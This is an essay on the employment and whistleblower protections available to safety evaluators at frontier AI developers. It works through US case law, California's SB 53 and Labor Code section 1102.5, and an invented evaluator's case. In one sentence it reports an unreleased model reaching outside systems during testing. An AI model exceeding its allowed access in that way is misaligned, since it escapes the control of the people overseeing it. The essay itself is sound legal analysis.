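# Employment Protection and Whistleblowing Rights for Safety Staff at AI Developers

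## Safety objections and employment at will

Companies that build advanced AI systems employ safety staff to test models and to assess and manage their risks. Sometimes one of these employees concludes that the company is about to release something it should not. In the United States, an employee who says so has no general right to keep the job. Most American employees, including safety staff, work at will, which means either side may end the employment at any time, for any reason the law does not forbid.

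Protection therefore depends on which reasons for firing the law forbids. Judges have made a few exceptions to employment at will, and some states have statutes on whistleblowing, the reporting of wrongdoing or danger by an insider. A federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Whistleblower Protection Act, would add more protections. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025, and it was still pending in December 2026. *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (2026), a Bloomberg Government article by two lawyers at a whistleblower firm, found few safeguards against retaliation specific to the AI sector.

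### Before a release

Much of the work consists of evaluations, which test whether a model can, for example, break into a computer network or help someone make a dangerous pathogen. Staff compare the results with the company's safety framework, a published document that lists the capabilities the company considers dangerous and the safeguards each one requires. Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, that version defined capability levels, set required safeguards for them, and committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place in time. Companies revise these documents often. Anthropic substantially rewrote its own in February 2026, and by July its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4, with sections on risk reports and external review.

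At OpenAI, an internal group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reads the reports on a model, judges how much risk remains after safeguards, and advises on whether the model is safe enough to deploy, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. Under the company's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, leadership can approve or reject the group's recommendations on safeguards, and a board committee oversees those decisions. Evaluators therefore supply evidence to the advisory group but do not make the decision themselves. An evaluator who keeps objecting after leadership has approved a release is objecting to a decision by their own employer.

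Test results can still strongly influence a company's decisions. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, based on internal evaluations over the previous few days and expert assessments, the company could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had "critical" cyber capabilities. Later that month, OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and began another version of its framework. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) traced those changes to an incident in which an unreleased model reached outside systems during testing. The hard cases for employment law arise when managers receive such evidence and the company releases the model anyway.

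### Forms of objection

Most objections start as internal dissent, such as a comment in a meeting, a memo to a manager, or a complaint to the board. An employee may go further and refuse to sign a safety report or to work on the release. Refusal puts the employer in a harder position than a memo does because the work stays undone, and the employer can call it insubordination.

An employee can also raise concerns outside the company by reporting them to government, such as a state attorney general or a federal agency. Another option is to disclose them to people with no official power, such as journalists, the public and the independent groups that evaluate models. Such disclosures can put the employee's job at risk. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in the autumn of 2026, saying they had mishandled sensitive information, but the researchers call this a pretext, according to KJZZ's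 *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). One of the three, Jasmine Wang, had dissented publicly by signing a petition asking the US government to pace AI development. In a post reproduced in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Wang counted 1,385 other signatories and guessed that they made up 8 to 10 per cent of all employees at frontier labs.

The last form, resignation, has drawn the most attention. In the spring of 2024, Jan Leike left OpenAI, saying that its safety culture had taken second place to new products. Daniel Kokotajlo also left, having lost confidence that the company would act responsibly. TIME's *Two Former OpenAI Employees On the Need for Whistleblower Protections* reported that 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter that June asking for a "right to warn" regulators, boards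 and the public. Employees who resign no longer have to follow the employer's orders, but they may still be bound by promises to stay silent. They also usually lose the legal claims that they might have had if they were dismissed. The main exception is constructive discharge, where conditions became so intolerable that a reasonable person would have had to leave.

The law treats these acts differently. A statute may protect a statement in a letter to a regulator but not the same statement in a newspaper, so someone who objects in four ways at once may have a different legal position for each.

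### Employment at will

California, where many of the largest AI companies have their headquarters, codifies at-will employment in Section 2922 of its Labor Code (2024). Either side may end a job of no fixed length at any time by notifying the other. The employer doesn't need a reason or have to follow any other procedure. The two sides can agree to different terms, but few employees are in a position to ask for them. According to the National Conference of State Legislatures, American companies typically negotiate individual employment agreements only with high-level staff. Union contracts, however, usually require cause for dismissal.

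Employment at will is a relatively recent rule. William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century English jurist, presumed that a hiring lasted one year, which suited farm work. According to Jacoby's *The Duration of Indefinite Employment Contracts in the United States and England*, English and American courts both held until the mid-nineteenth century that neither side could end an indefinite employment contract at will. English courts later came to require reasonable notice, which was brief for manual workers and sometimes lengthy for salaried ones. American courts instead adopted a strict presumption that any employee could quit or be dismissed at any time.

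The American version of the at-will rule owes a good deal to an 1877 treatise on master and servant by Horace Wood, a former railroad lawyer, who wrote that the rule was "inflexible" and uniform across all kinds of work. Courts adopted the rule. In *Payne v. Western & Atlantic Railroad*, which the Mackinac Center, a Michigan think tank, describes as the most quoted case of the period, the Tennessee Supreme Court held that employers may dismiss "for good cause or for no cause, or even for bad cause." The US Supreme Court struck down a federal law in 1908 and a state law in 1915 that interfered with the rule, holding that they violated liberty of contract.

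Scholars disagree about why the rule won. Older accounts point to the move from farms to factories and the rising prestige of contract. VanderVelde (2021), in *The Anti-Republican Origins of the At-Will Doctrine*, stresses that people close to the railroads proposed it just as the drive for workers' independence that followed the abolition of slavery was fading. VanderVelde finds that other treatises of the time offered rules based on the customs of each trade, or dismissed employment at will as too flimsy to count as a contract. The usual justification for the rule was that a worker can quit at any moment, so the employer should be equally free to end the job. The Illinois Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1981, reasoning that employees of large corporations develop specialised skills that are hard to sell elsewhere and that they do not bargain as equals. Safety evaluators fit that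 description only in part, because they are well paid and their skills are in demand, but few companies train models at the frontier.

Congress and the courts have since limited the rule. In 1964 Congress banned dismissal on grounds such as race, religion and sex. Courts added three exceptions, which Muhl (2001) surveyed state by state in *The employment-at-will doctrine*. The public policy exception gives an employee a claim when the dismissal violates a policy established in law, as when an employer fires someone for refusing to commit a crime. The implied contract exception applies when an employer's handbook, practices or spoken assurances amount to a promise of job security. The good faith exception imposes a duty of fair dealing, which courts have interpreted as barring either malicious dismissals or, at its broadest, any dismissal without just cause. According to Muhl, as of October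 1, 2000, 43 states recognised the public policy exception, 38 recognised implied contracts and 11 recognised the duty of good faith.

California appears in all three of Muhl's columns, but its entry for good faith needs a correction. Four days after the date of that count, the California Supreme Court held in *Guz v. Bechtel National, Inc.* (2000) that the duty of good faith cannot add protections the parties never agreed on, so it does not change a job's at-will status.

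Lee's *The History of Job (In)Security* traces the rise and fall of a late-twentieth-century effort to win a just-cause standard across the country through courts and legislatures. One state, Montana, has abandoned at-will employment for most of its workers. Its legislature passed a wrongful discharge act in 1987, and under section 39-2-904 of the Montana Code Annotated, *Elements of wrongful discharge* (2023), firing an employee without good cause is wrongful once the employee has completed probation. It is also wrongful to fire an employee in retaliation for reporting a violation of public policy, or solely for the employee's lawful speech.

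Montana's good-cause standard is looser than it sounds. Section 39-2-903 of the Montana Code Annotated, *Definitions* (2023), defines good cause as any reasonable job-related ground, including a material breach of the employer's written policies and "other legitimate business reasons" within the employer's reasonable judgment. The act also gives employers the broadest discretion over managers and supervisors.

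### Unfair and unlawful dismissals

John Guz worked for the engineering company Bechtel for more than twenty years, with steady raises and generally favourable reviews. In 1992 Bechtel announced it was closing his six-person unit and moving the work to another office, citing costs and a fall in workload. Guz argued that the fall in workload was a pretext, and that Bechtel was unhappy with the unit and wanted to dismiss its members without the warnings its own disciplinary policy promised.

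The California Supreme Court held that Bechtel was free to close the unit even if dissatisfaction had influenced the decision. Long and praiseworthy service did not by itself create a right to stay. Guz could still argue only that Bechtel had broken its written rules for choosing whom to lay off, because written policies can bind an employer as a contract. But an at-will employer may otherwise act "peremptorily, arbitrarily, or inconsistently," without prior warning or a fair procedure, the court wrote in a passage reproduced by the legal research site Alexi.

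A dismissal can therefore be unfair and still be lawful. It becomes unlawful when the employer acts for a reason that a statute or a court-made exception forbids, or breaks a contract. If the employer needs good cause, dismissing someone on a pretext is itself a breach, because the employer has no honest reason for the dismissal. An at-will employer, however, may lie about its reason without doing anything that a court will remedy. The lie helps the employee only as evidence that the true reason was forbidden, so the employee must first identify a rule that forbids it.

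### The evaluator's case

This invented case tests each rule on the same facts. An evaluator who tests models before release works at will in San Francisco for a large frontier developer. SB 53, California's 2025 statute on advanced AI, defines a "frontier developer" as a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Nine days before a model is due for release, the evaluator's results suggest that it gives expert-level help with a pathogen, beyond the limit in the company's published safety framework.

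She objects in writing to her manager, refuses to sign the safety report, writes to the California Attorney General, and shows her results to an outside evaluation group. The managers release the model. Twenty-one days after her written objection, the company dismisses her for mishandling confidential information. Her salary is $280,000, and another $280,000 in company equity vests each year, so a year without the job costs her $560,000 before any new earnings.

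Her results suggest a danger but do not prove one, so she may be wrong. The three-week gap is short enough to look suspicious. But she showed internal results to outsiders, which the company can cite as a real breach of its rules even if her memo was what angered the managers. At-will employment alone gives her no claim, so she needs a rule that protects at least one of her four acts and proof that the act contributed to her dismissal.

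In a variant of the case that changes only the harm she fears, her tests suggest that the model fosters emotional dependence among teenage users, which breaches neither the company's framework nor any statute she can name. Frameworks tend to concentrate on other dangers. The one OpenAI (2026) published in May to meet new legal requirements covers subjects including cyber offence, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in 2025, it left out persuasion, saying that such risks did not fit its definition of severe harm. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi found this decision unconvincing.

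Moving to Montana would change her position more in the variant than in the main case. After completing probation there, she could challenge the dismissal without naming a law that the model's release had broken, because the dispute would be about whether the company had good cause to fire her. She might still lose, since sharing test results with outsiders could well be a material breach of a written policy. In San Francisco, a court would not consider whether the company had good cause unless she first showed that a contract or a law exempted her from the at-will rule.

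## Dismissal that violates public policy

The public policy exception to employment at will comes closer than the others to protecting a safety objector. It allows a dismissed employee to sue in tort, so the claim rests on a duty the law imposes on every employer rather than on the employment contract. The employee must prove that the defendant employed and dismissed her, that the reason for the dismissal violated a public policy, and that the dismissal harmed her.

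Many of these cases depend on whether a public policy was at stake. The policy must already be established in law, and states disagree about which kinds of law count. The judge, not the jury, decides whether such a policy exists. Under the New Jersey Courts' model jury instructions, jurors decide only whether the dismissal violated a policy that the judge has already identified. An employer can therefore end a case before trial by showing that the employee has not pointed to any law.

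Successful claims generally fall into four categories, which the Supreme Court of California listed in *Gantt v. Sentry Insurance* (1992). An employer may not dismiss someone for refusing to commit perjury or otherwise break the law, for performing a legal duty such as jury service, for exercising a legal right such as taking part in union activities, or for reporting a breach of a law of public importance. An evaluator dismissed for refusing to sign a safety report would have to show that signing would have broken the law, and one dismissed for objecting in a memo would have to show that the memo reported such a breach.

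### California's test

California's rule began with employees who refused to commit crimes. In 1959 a state appeal court allowed a claim against the Teamsters union by an employee who had refused to lie under oath to a legislative committee. The Supreme Court of California built on that decision in *Tameny v. Atlantic Richfield Co.* (1980). Gordon Tameny alleged that the oil company had fired him after 15 years because he would not help it fix retail petrol prices. The court held that he could sue in tort, since an employer has no authority to order an employee to commit a crime. California lawyers still call a public policy claim a Tameny claim.

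Daniel Foley's case was harder because nobody had asked him to do anything illegal. Foley, a branch manager in Los Angeles, told his company that the FBI was investigating his boss for embezzling from a former employer. The company fired him in 1983, and the boss later pleaded guilty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fired Workers’ Right to Sue Limited*. In *Foley v. Interactive Data Corp* (1988), the Supreme Court of California still rejected his public policy claim, because his report served only the company's private interest in knowing whom it employed.

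The court's test, which the Supreme Court of California restated in *Green v. Ralee Engineering Co* (1998), is whether the law would enforce an agreement between the employer and the employee to do the opposite of what the employee did. If it would, no public policy is at stake. A company and a manager could validly agree that the manager need not pass on bad news about a colleague's past, but they could not validly agree to fix prices. A year after Foley lost, a California appeal court followed the decision in *American Computer Corp. v. Superior Court (Miletic)* (1989). Zoran Miletic had questioned his company's officers about what he believed was embezzlement from the company, and the court held that this too served only the company.

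*Gantt* settled which sources of public policy can support a claim. Vincent Gantt, a sales manager at Sentry Insurance, supported a colleague who said that another manager had sexually harassed her. When the state investigated, Gantt felt that the company's lawyer was pressing him to change his account, but he told the investigators what he knew. Less than two months later, Sentry demoted him. He took another job, sued and won. The Supreme Court of California upheld his claim because a state statute makes it a crime to obstruct such an investigation.

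The court then set out conditions for every later case. The policy must protect society at large, be fundamental and well established by the time of the dismissal, and rest on a constitution or a statute. *Green* later extended the accepted sources to include regulations made under a statute.

The court applied these conditions strictly in *Turner v. Anheuser-Busch* (1994), in which an employee said the brewer had forced him out for complaining about breaches of its operating practices and union agreements. He referred vaguely to federal alcohol and firearms laws but cited no provision that applied. The Supreme Court of California later explained in *Green* that he lost because the tort does not enforce an employer's internal policies. This is a problem for safety staff at AI developers, whose objections often concern the company's own safety framework.

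### Three safety objectors

George Geary sold steel tubing to the oil and gas industry for United States Steel, where he had worked at will since 1953. He believed the company had not adequately tested a new casing for use under high pressure, and that the casing endangered anyone who used it. When his superiors told him to follow directions, he agreed, but he kept objecting and took the matter to a vice-president. By his account, the company then re-evaluated the casing and withdrew it from the market. The company dismissed him without notice in July 1967.

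The Supreme Court of Pennsylvania, in *Geary v. United States Steel Corp* (1974), rejected Geary's claim by four votes to three. The case had not reached trial, so the court had to assume that his account was true. (The company denied withdrawing the casing because of him, and offered to prove that it had sold the casing for several years without incident.) The majority inferred that Geary had "made a nuisance of himself" by going over his superiors' heads and that the company had dismissed him to keep order. His good intentions did not help his claim, since most dismissed employees could also say they meant well. The majority rejected as speculation his argument that selling the casing might have exposed the company to criminal liability.

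The majority also stressed that Geary had no expert qualifications and no responsibility for product safety. It acknowledged that an employer's power of dismissal is especially open to abuse where a job requires "independent, expert judgment in matters of product safety." That description fits a safety evaluator quite well. However, the majority did not decide how such an employee's claim would fare, and it recognized no claim for anyone who could not show a clear mandate of public policy.

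Justice Roberts, dissenting, thought that Geary's dismissal already violated public policy. He reasoned that preventing injuries was a basic aim of the law and that courts regularly compensated people hurt by defective products. Roberts also pointed out that employees have a legal duty to give their employer relevant information, so the company that fired Geary for speaking could also have fired him for saying nothing.

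Grace Pierce had the expertise that Geary lacked. She was a physician who directed research on therapeutic drugs at Ortho Pharmaceutical, and her job included setting up procedures to test drug safety. In 1975 she was the only physician on a team developing loperamide, a liquid medicine for diarrhoea in infants, children and elderly people. The formula contained saccharin, which some researchers suspected of causing cancer. The team agreed that the formula was unsuitable for the United States, and a version with less saccharin might have taken about three months to develop. Everyone except Pierce then decided to go ahead with the existing formula, apparently because the marketing division wanted it.

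Pierce objected in a memo and told her supervisor that continuing would violate the Hippocratic oath as she understood it. He took her off the project. She resigned a month later, after a meeting convinced her that she was being demoted.

In *Pierce v. Ortho Pharmaceutical Corp* (1980), the Supreme Court of New Jersey gave the state's employees a claim for wrongful dismissal if they are fired "contrary to a clear mandate of public policy," but it rejected Pierce's own claim. The mandate may come from legislation, regulations, agency or court decisions, or in some instances a professional code of ethics. Pierce relied on the Hippocratic oath's promise to do no harm, which the majority found too general to forbid research that did not yet involve patients. Ortho could not test the drug on people until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had reviewed its application, which it had not yet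 submitted.

Pierce had also weakened her case by describing saccharin as controversial, not as harmful, and her lawyer conceded that she would not ask a jury to decide whether the formula was safe. The majority therefore treated the dispute as a difference of opinion between doctors. It warned of chaos if a single researcher could decide, on grounds of conscience, whether a project continued. But it added that the case would have been "far different" if the FDA had refused permission and Ortho had insisted on human tests anyway.

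Richard Green was a quality control inspector for Ralee Engineering, which made fuselage and wing parts. From 1990 he noticed that the company was shipping parts that had failed his team's inspections. He complained to supervisors, managers and the company president, but never to the government. Ralee changed its practices for one customer, Northrop, but Green said it kept sending defective parts to another, Boeing. He began photocopying inspection reports as proof. In March 1991 Ralee closed its night shift, citing a fall in orders. It dismissed Green but kept several other night-shift inspectors, some with less experience.

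Ralee argued that it could dismiss Green even if his complaints were the reason, because no statute or constitutional provision prohibited its shipping practices. The Supreme Court of California disagreed by five votes to two. Congress had instructed the Federal Aviation Administration to set minimum safety standards for aircraft. The agency's regulations required manufacturers such as Boeing to maintain inspection systems that covered their suppliers' parts. Those regulations carried out a statute meant to protect the public, so they could support a claim. They applied directly to Boeing, not Ralee, but the majority thought no reasonable supplier could read them and believe it was free to ship defective parts.

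Green also did not have to prove that Ralee had broken the law, because a reasonably based suspicion was enough. His complaints counted even though he had made them only inside the company, at a time when California's whistleblower statute protected only reports to government agencies. He had not cited any regulation to his managers, but the court held that telling Ralee it was shipping defective parts for passenger aircraft gave it sufficient notice.

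Green could go to trial because a law supported his objection, which was the main difference between his case and those of Geary and Pierce. Geary was apparently right about the casing, since his employer withdrew it, and Pierce was a senior expert speaking within her own field, but neither fact made up for the lack of a supporting law. Pierce's case was also weaker because a regulator would review the drug before anyone took it, whereas Ralee was already shipping its parts.

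The three results also depended on what the lawyers and judges happened to find. Justice Pashman, dissenting in *Pierce*, listed four ethical codes on medical experiments and a state statute on gross malpractice, any of which might have supplied the mandate. The majority answered that Pierce had not relied on them. Green's lawyers had at first cited the entire Federal Aviation Act. The appeal court identified the key regulations through its own research, without which Green might have lost as Pierce did.

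New Jersey later enacted a whistleblower statute that grew out of *Pierce*. In *Mehlman v. Mobil Oil Corporation*, the Supreme Court of New Jersey applied the "clear mandate" test under that statute to an employee who had objected to the sale in Japan of petrol containing five per cent or more benzene. He met the test even though the people at risk lived abroad. Unlike Pierce, he could describe a specific hazard and its measured level.

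### Professional codes of ethics

In *Pierce*, the Supreme Court of New Jersey quoted a law professor's example of an engineer who will lose his job unless he falsifies his data or approves a product that fails to meet minimum standards. An AI evaluator under pressure to sign a favourable report is in a similar position but, unlike the engineer, may have no standards to cite.

Some employees have relied successfully on the rules of their profession. A Nicolet College textbook describes the case of Mariani, a Colorado accountant whose employer asked her to knowingly misrepresent facts. A state rule forbade certified accountants to do that or to subordinate their judgement to others, and the court held that the rule provided a clear mandate of public policy. California allows in-house lawyers to sue in most circumstances if their company dismissed them for following a mandatory ethical duty.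 The Supreme Court of California noted in *Green* that the State Bar adopts those duties under a statute and with the court's approval.

No comparable body licenses AI evaluators. A voluntary code might help an evaluator show that her concern was reasonable, but in California it would not establish a public policy unless a statute supported it. In New Jersey it conceivably could, although the court in *Pierce* excluded codes that serve only the interests of the profession. An evaluator who relies on her conscience alone is in much the same position as Pierce, whose claim failed.

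### Resignation treated as dismissal

In California, constructive discharge can support a public policy claim. Gantt resigned after Sentry demoted him to sales representative and refused to give him existing accounts, which he said he needed to survive in the new job. His new supervisor had also warned that he would be fired if he undermined the supervisor's authority. The jury found that this treatment amounted to a dismissal. In Pierce's case, the trial judge thought a jury could decide whether Ortho had induced her to resign, and the New Jersey Supreme Court did not decide whether a resignation would otherwise bar the claim.

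A safety evaluator could face similar pressure if managers took her off pathogen testing, lowered her rating and told her she had no future at the company. The tort does not apply if she resigns by choice. Even if a court treated her resignation as a discharge, she would need to identify a public policy that the discharge violated. The court was willing to assume that Ortho had discharged Pierce because of her objections, but she still lost.

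### Washington, Texas and New York

AI developers also employ people in other states, where the same objection can have a very different legal effect. Washington takes a broad approach. In *Gantt*, the Supreme Court of California grouped Washington's leading case, *Thompson v. St. Regis Paper Co.* (1984), with decisions that allow public policy to come from sources other than constitutions and statutes, including earlier court rulings. An evaluator in Seattle could therefore rely on a suitable court decision about dangerous products, while one in San Francisco would also need a supporting statute or regulation.

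Texas recognises a much narrower claim. In *Sabine Pilot Service, Inc. v. Hauck* (1985), the state's supreme court protected an employee dismissed solely for refusing to perform an illegal act that carries criminal penalties. The same court declined to go much further in 1990. In *Green*, the Supreme Court of California described the Texas exceptions as limited to refusals of that kind and to dismissals meant to avoid paying into a pension fund. Under this rule, an employee dismissed for writing a memo like Green's would have no protection, and one dismissed for refusing to sign a report would be protected only if signing were a crime.

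New York rejected the tort altogether. In *Murphy v. American Home Products Corp.* (1983), an executive alleged that his company had dismissed him for exposing improper accounting. The state's highest court held that only the legislature should decide whether employers are liable for such dismissals, so an employee in New York needs a statute that protects her. Some other states took the same view. *Pierce* cites an Alabama decision against a hospital employee who alleged that her employer had fired her for refusing to falsify medical records.

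### Judicial restraint

The New York court argued partly that a legislature is better equipped to decide the question, because it can hear from everyone affected, investigate the likely consequences and write different standards for different kinds of job, while a court hears only from the two sides in front of it. The dissenting judges in *Green* added that California's legislature had already made employment at will the general rule. They thought "public policy" was so elastic that judges could use it to enforce their own preferences, and Justice Brown asked whether it was anything more than what a majority of the court said it was.

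Employers also need to know in advance which dismissals are unlawful. Justice Baxter complained that after *Green* a company would have to study thousands of regulations, including those written for its customers. The majority in *Geary* worried that the threat of lawsuits might make managers reluctant to act on their judgement of employees. It quoted a law review article, which argued that this would be worst for senior staff because the reasons for dismissing them are harder to explain to a jury.

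Other judges found these arguments unpersuasive. In *Gantt*, the Supreme Court of California reasoned that courts had always refused to enforce contracts that harm the public, and that refusing to uphold a dismissal that does the same was a small extension of that practice. The majority in *Green* added that a judge who relies on a regulation is not inventing a policy, since the legislature chose the goal and an agency carried it out. Justice Kennard would also have accepted court decisions and ethical codes as sources of policy, because an employer's lawyers can look those up as easily as statutes. In *Geary*, Justice Roberts answered the fear of excessive litigation by noting that courts routinely separate good claims from bad ones.

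The point about notice has little force against an AI developer that knows exactly what limits it set in its own safety framework. The point about competence is stronger. Judges and jurors are poorly placed to decide whether a model gives dangerous help with a pathogen, and the majority in *Pierce* was right that experts can disagree in good faith. But the standard in *Green* avoids much of this problem, because a jury only has to decide whether the employee's suspicion was reasonable. Restraint is also particularly harmful in a new industry, because employees who warn about a new kind of danger, however serious, have no policy to cite until a legislature or agency acts.

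Justice Brown suggested, as a compromise, that courts allow the tort only where a statute protects employees from some abuse but gives them no remedy for it. California has not adopted that limit. The court had already held in *Gantt* that a public policy claim can exist alongside statutory remedies. This matters for AI objectors because the newer whistleblower laws provide their own remedies.

### The evaluator's dissent and refusal

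The evaluator's memo to her manager resembles Green's complaints because she tests products before the public uses them and raised a specific danger inside the company. She does not have to prove that she was right, but her claim must rest on a law. If the company had dismissed her in 2024, her claim would probably have failed for the same reason as the claim in *Turner*, since the limit on help with pathogens appeared only in her employer's own framework.

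SB 53 gives her a much better argument. The statute, in force since January 2026, requires a large frontier developer to publish a safety framework and comply with it, so releasing a model beyond the framework's limits may break the law as well as a company promise. Similarly, Ralee's inspection procedures mattered in *Green* because they were part of a system that federal law required. The policy behind SB 53 is also clearly public under the test from *Foley*, because it is hard to imagine a court enforcing an agreement that an evaluator would never tell her managers about a suspected breach that could kill many people.

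The company could argue that SB 53 mostly imposes duties of procedure and disclosure, and leaves each developer to set its own limits. Ralee made a comparable argument, that the aviation regulations were merely procedural, and lost. A better argument would be that the framework allows managers to weigh the evidence and accept some risk, so the evaluator's complaint is a professional disagreement like Pierce's. Much would depend on the framework's wording, since one that forbids release above a stated threshold would help the evaluator more than one that requires leadership to consider the test results.

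The evaluator's facts are stronger than Pierce's in other respects. Pierce called saccharin controversial, whereas the evaluator has results that suggest a danger. The FDA had to approve Pierce's drug before any patient could take it, but no agency has to approve the model, and its release was imminent.

A California court following *Green* would probably accept SB 53 as a source of public policy for an employee who reasonably suspects a breach of the framework. It is too early to expect an appellate ruling on the point. Green waited more than seven years after his dismissal for the state supreme court's decision.

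The same reasoning may not help staff at smaller companies. In *Jennings v. Marralle* (1994), the Supreme Court of California refused to let an employee base a public policy claim for age discrimination on a statute that exempted small employers. A developer that SB 53 does not cover could argue that the legislature deliberately left it out. Its employee could reply that the aviation regulations did not cover Ralee either, but Ralee supplied a company that they did cover.

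The evaluator's claim over her refusal to sign the safety report depends on what her signature would have meant. If it would have certified that the model met the framework's limits, which she believed it did not, and the company planned to use the report in its public statements, she could say that she had refused to help it make the false statements about risk that SB 53 forbids. Her position would be close to that of Tameny or the Colorado accountant. If the signature only confirmed that she had run the tests, or that managers had accepted the remaining risk, signing would not have broken any law. The company could treat her refusal as insubordination, as the court in *Pierce* allowed for employees who refuse work on moral grounds alone.

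In the variant about teenage users, neither act has this protection because she has no law to cite. The harm is of public concern, and her evidence may be just as good, but California courts will not infer a policy from a general wish to protect children. In Washington or New Jersey she could look for a policy in more places, but she would still need a specific one. In Texas she would lose unless the company had told her to commit a crime, and in New York she would have no claim in tort even in the main case.

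## Reports that the employer has broken the law

Besides the tort, California employees can rely on section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code, which forbids employers in every industry to retaliate against an employee for reporting a suspected breach of the law. When the legislature enacted the section in 1984, it covered only reports to government. According to Justice Liu's history in *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's, Inc* (2023), the legislature added protection in 2003 for employees who refuse to break the law, after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. In 2013 it added protection for complaints made inside a company.

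### The terms of section 1102.5

The main rule, in subdivision (b) (text on FindLaw), protects an employee who discloses information to a government or law enforcement agency, to a person with authority over her, or to another employee with authority to investigate, discover or correct the violation. It also protects her if she gives information to a public body that is holding an inquiry. She must have reasonable cause to believe that the information discloses a violation of a state or federal statute, or of a local, state or federal rule. The employer is also liable if it dismisses her because it thinks she has made such a report or may make one.

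Subdivision (a) prohibits a company from adopting a policy that prevents employees from making these reports. Subdivision (h) prohibits it from punishing an employee because a relative made one, which matters in the Bay Area, where spouses often both work in AI. However, subdivision (g) exempts an employer's action against an employee who violates the confidentiality of trade secrets, and unpublished test results on an unreleased model could well be trade secrets.

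The section mostly leaves out contractors. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research organisation LawAI, describes this as a serious gap because developers often hire contractors to evaluate models and probe them for weaknesses. Someone who works full-time for one developer on a long contract might persuade a court that she is really an employee. Subdivision (i) also extends the section to companies that use workers supplied by a labour contractor, so an evaluator employed by a staffing agency may have a claim against the developer itself.

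The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 4603. Whistleblower Protection* (2023), the model instruction that judges read to juries, requires the employee to have believed, with reasonable cause, that the company was breaking the law. She does not have to be right about the law or name a statute in her report, and her motives are irrelevant. A report that the company's policies are "merely unwise, wasteful, gross misconduct, or the like" does not qualify.

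That last condition excludes much of what safety staff write. In *Kolla's*, a court-appointed lawyer arguing the employer's side warned that a generous reading would turn everyday workplace disputes into whistleblower cases. Liu answered that the belief must be objectively reasonable, and that the section does not cover mere disagreements over discretionary decisions or policy choices. "This risk is too high to accept" is, on its face, such a disagreement, while "This risk is above the limit that the law requires us to observe" is a report of a violation, even if both statements rest on the same test results.

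### Reporting risk as part of the job

Because reporting results is part of an evaluator's job, an employer can argue that an evaluator who reports a dangerous result is no more a whistleblower than an accountant who finds an error in the books. Behind this argument is a practical worry that if every audit finding counted as whistleblowing, a company might fear a lawsuit whenever it dismissed a bad auditor.

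Some courts have accepted this reasoning. In *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006), the US Supreme Court rejected the free speech claim of a Los Angeles prosecutor who said his superiors had punished him for a memo about a misleading search warrant affidavit. Writing such memos was part of his job, and the majority held that the First Amendment does not protect what public employees say while carrying out their official duties. A federal appeals court had read the whistleblower statute for federal employees similarly in 2001. Congress overrode that reading in 2012, but federal employees whose main job is to investigate and disclose wrongdoing still face an additional burden of proof. Safety evaluators are probably the nearest equivalent to these employees in an AI company.

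California's 2013 amendments protect a disclosure "regardless of whether disclosing the information is part of the employee's job duties." Aaron Killgore's case shows the effect of this wording. Killgore managed projects for SpecPro, which prepares environmental assessments for government agencies. In 2017 his team was assessing an Army Reserve plan to land helicopters at a site in Texas. They learned that the Army had already trained there for more than a decade and had kept little record of the effects. The Army's project leader told them to leave out the earlier flights and finish in three months, although such assessments often took nine to eighteen.

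Killgore told her that the omission would violate federal environmental law, and by his account he told his supervisor at SpecPro the same. The supervisor told him to do what the client asked. In June the project leader complained about Killgore at a meeting with SpecPro's managers, and the supervisor fired him that afternoon.

The trial judge dismissed the retaliation claim, partly because reporting such problems was one of Killgore's normal duties. The federal appeals court for the western states revived it in *Killgore v. SpecPro Professional Services, LLC* (2022). Judge Sanchez wrote that job duties made no difference under the amended statute. The supervisor counted as a recipient of the report because he had authority over Killgore, whether or not he could make the Army comply. The project leader also counted because she worked for a government agency, even though Killgore was accusing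 her. On that reading, an evaluator would be reporting to government if she warned a federal agency that was buying or testing her company's model.

SpecPro also argued that nobody had broken the law yet, because the assessment was unfinished when the company fired Killgore. Sanchez rejected this, since an employer could otherwise escape liability by dismissing the employee before completing the illegal act. This matters to evaluators because they do most of their work before a release. But the court agreed with SpecPro that a complaint about a tight deadline alone is not a protected disclosure. Killgore's complaint counted because he linked the deadline to a report that he thought would be unlawfully incomplete. An evaluator who complains that managers have halved her testing time would likewise need to link the cut to something she thinks is unlawful.

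In *Kolla's*, the Supreme Court of California unanimously held that to "disclose" a violation includes reporting or complaining about it to someone who already knows. A bartender at a nightclub in Orange County complained to the owner in 2014 that he had not paid her for three shifts. He fired her and threatened to report her to immigration authorities. A state appeal court held that she had disclosed nothing, because the owner already knew that he had not paid her. The Supreme Court reversed, reasoning that wrongdoers are often well placed to correct their own violations, and that employees would hesitate to back up a colleague who had already complained if only new information counted.

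By the time an evaluator at an AI developer objects to a release, her managers have usually seen the results, and several of her colleagues may have raised the same concern. The company still cannot defeat her claim by showing that the people she told already knew.

A protected report does not guarantee that an employee will win in court. The law firm Proskauer describes *Han v. Pfizer*, in which a compliance analyst lost before trial despite evidence that he had made protected reports of suspected illegality. The company had dismissed him for performance reasons.

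### Refusing to take part

Subdivision (c) forbids retaliation against an employee for refusing to take part in an activity that would result in a violation of the law. It is narrower than (b) because a reasonable belief that the activity is illegal is not enough. The Judicial Council of California explains that the activity must actually break the law, and that the judge decides this before the jury considers whether the employer punished the refusal.

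An employee who is reasonably mistaken about whether her employer has broken the law is therefore protected if she writes a memo about it, but not if she refuses to do the work. This distinction makes some sense, because a refusal stops the work while a memo leaves the decision with managers. But it puts the greater legal risk on the employee who takes her concern seriously enough to refuse. She may have only a few days of test results before a release, and a court may later have much better evidence about whether the model crossed a legal limit.

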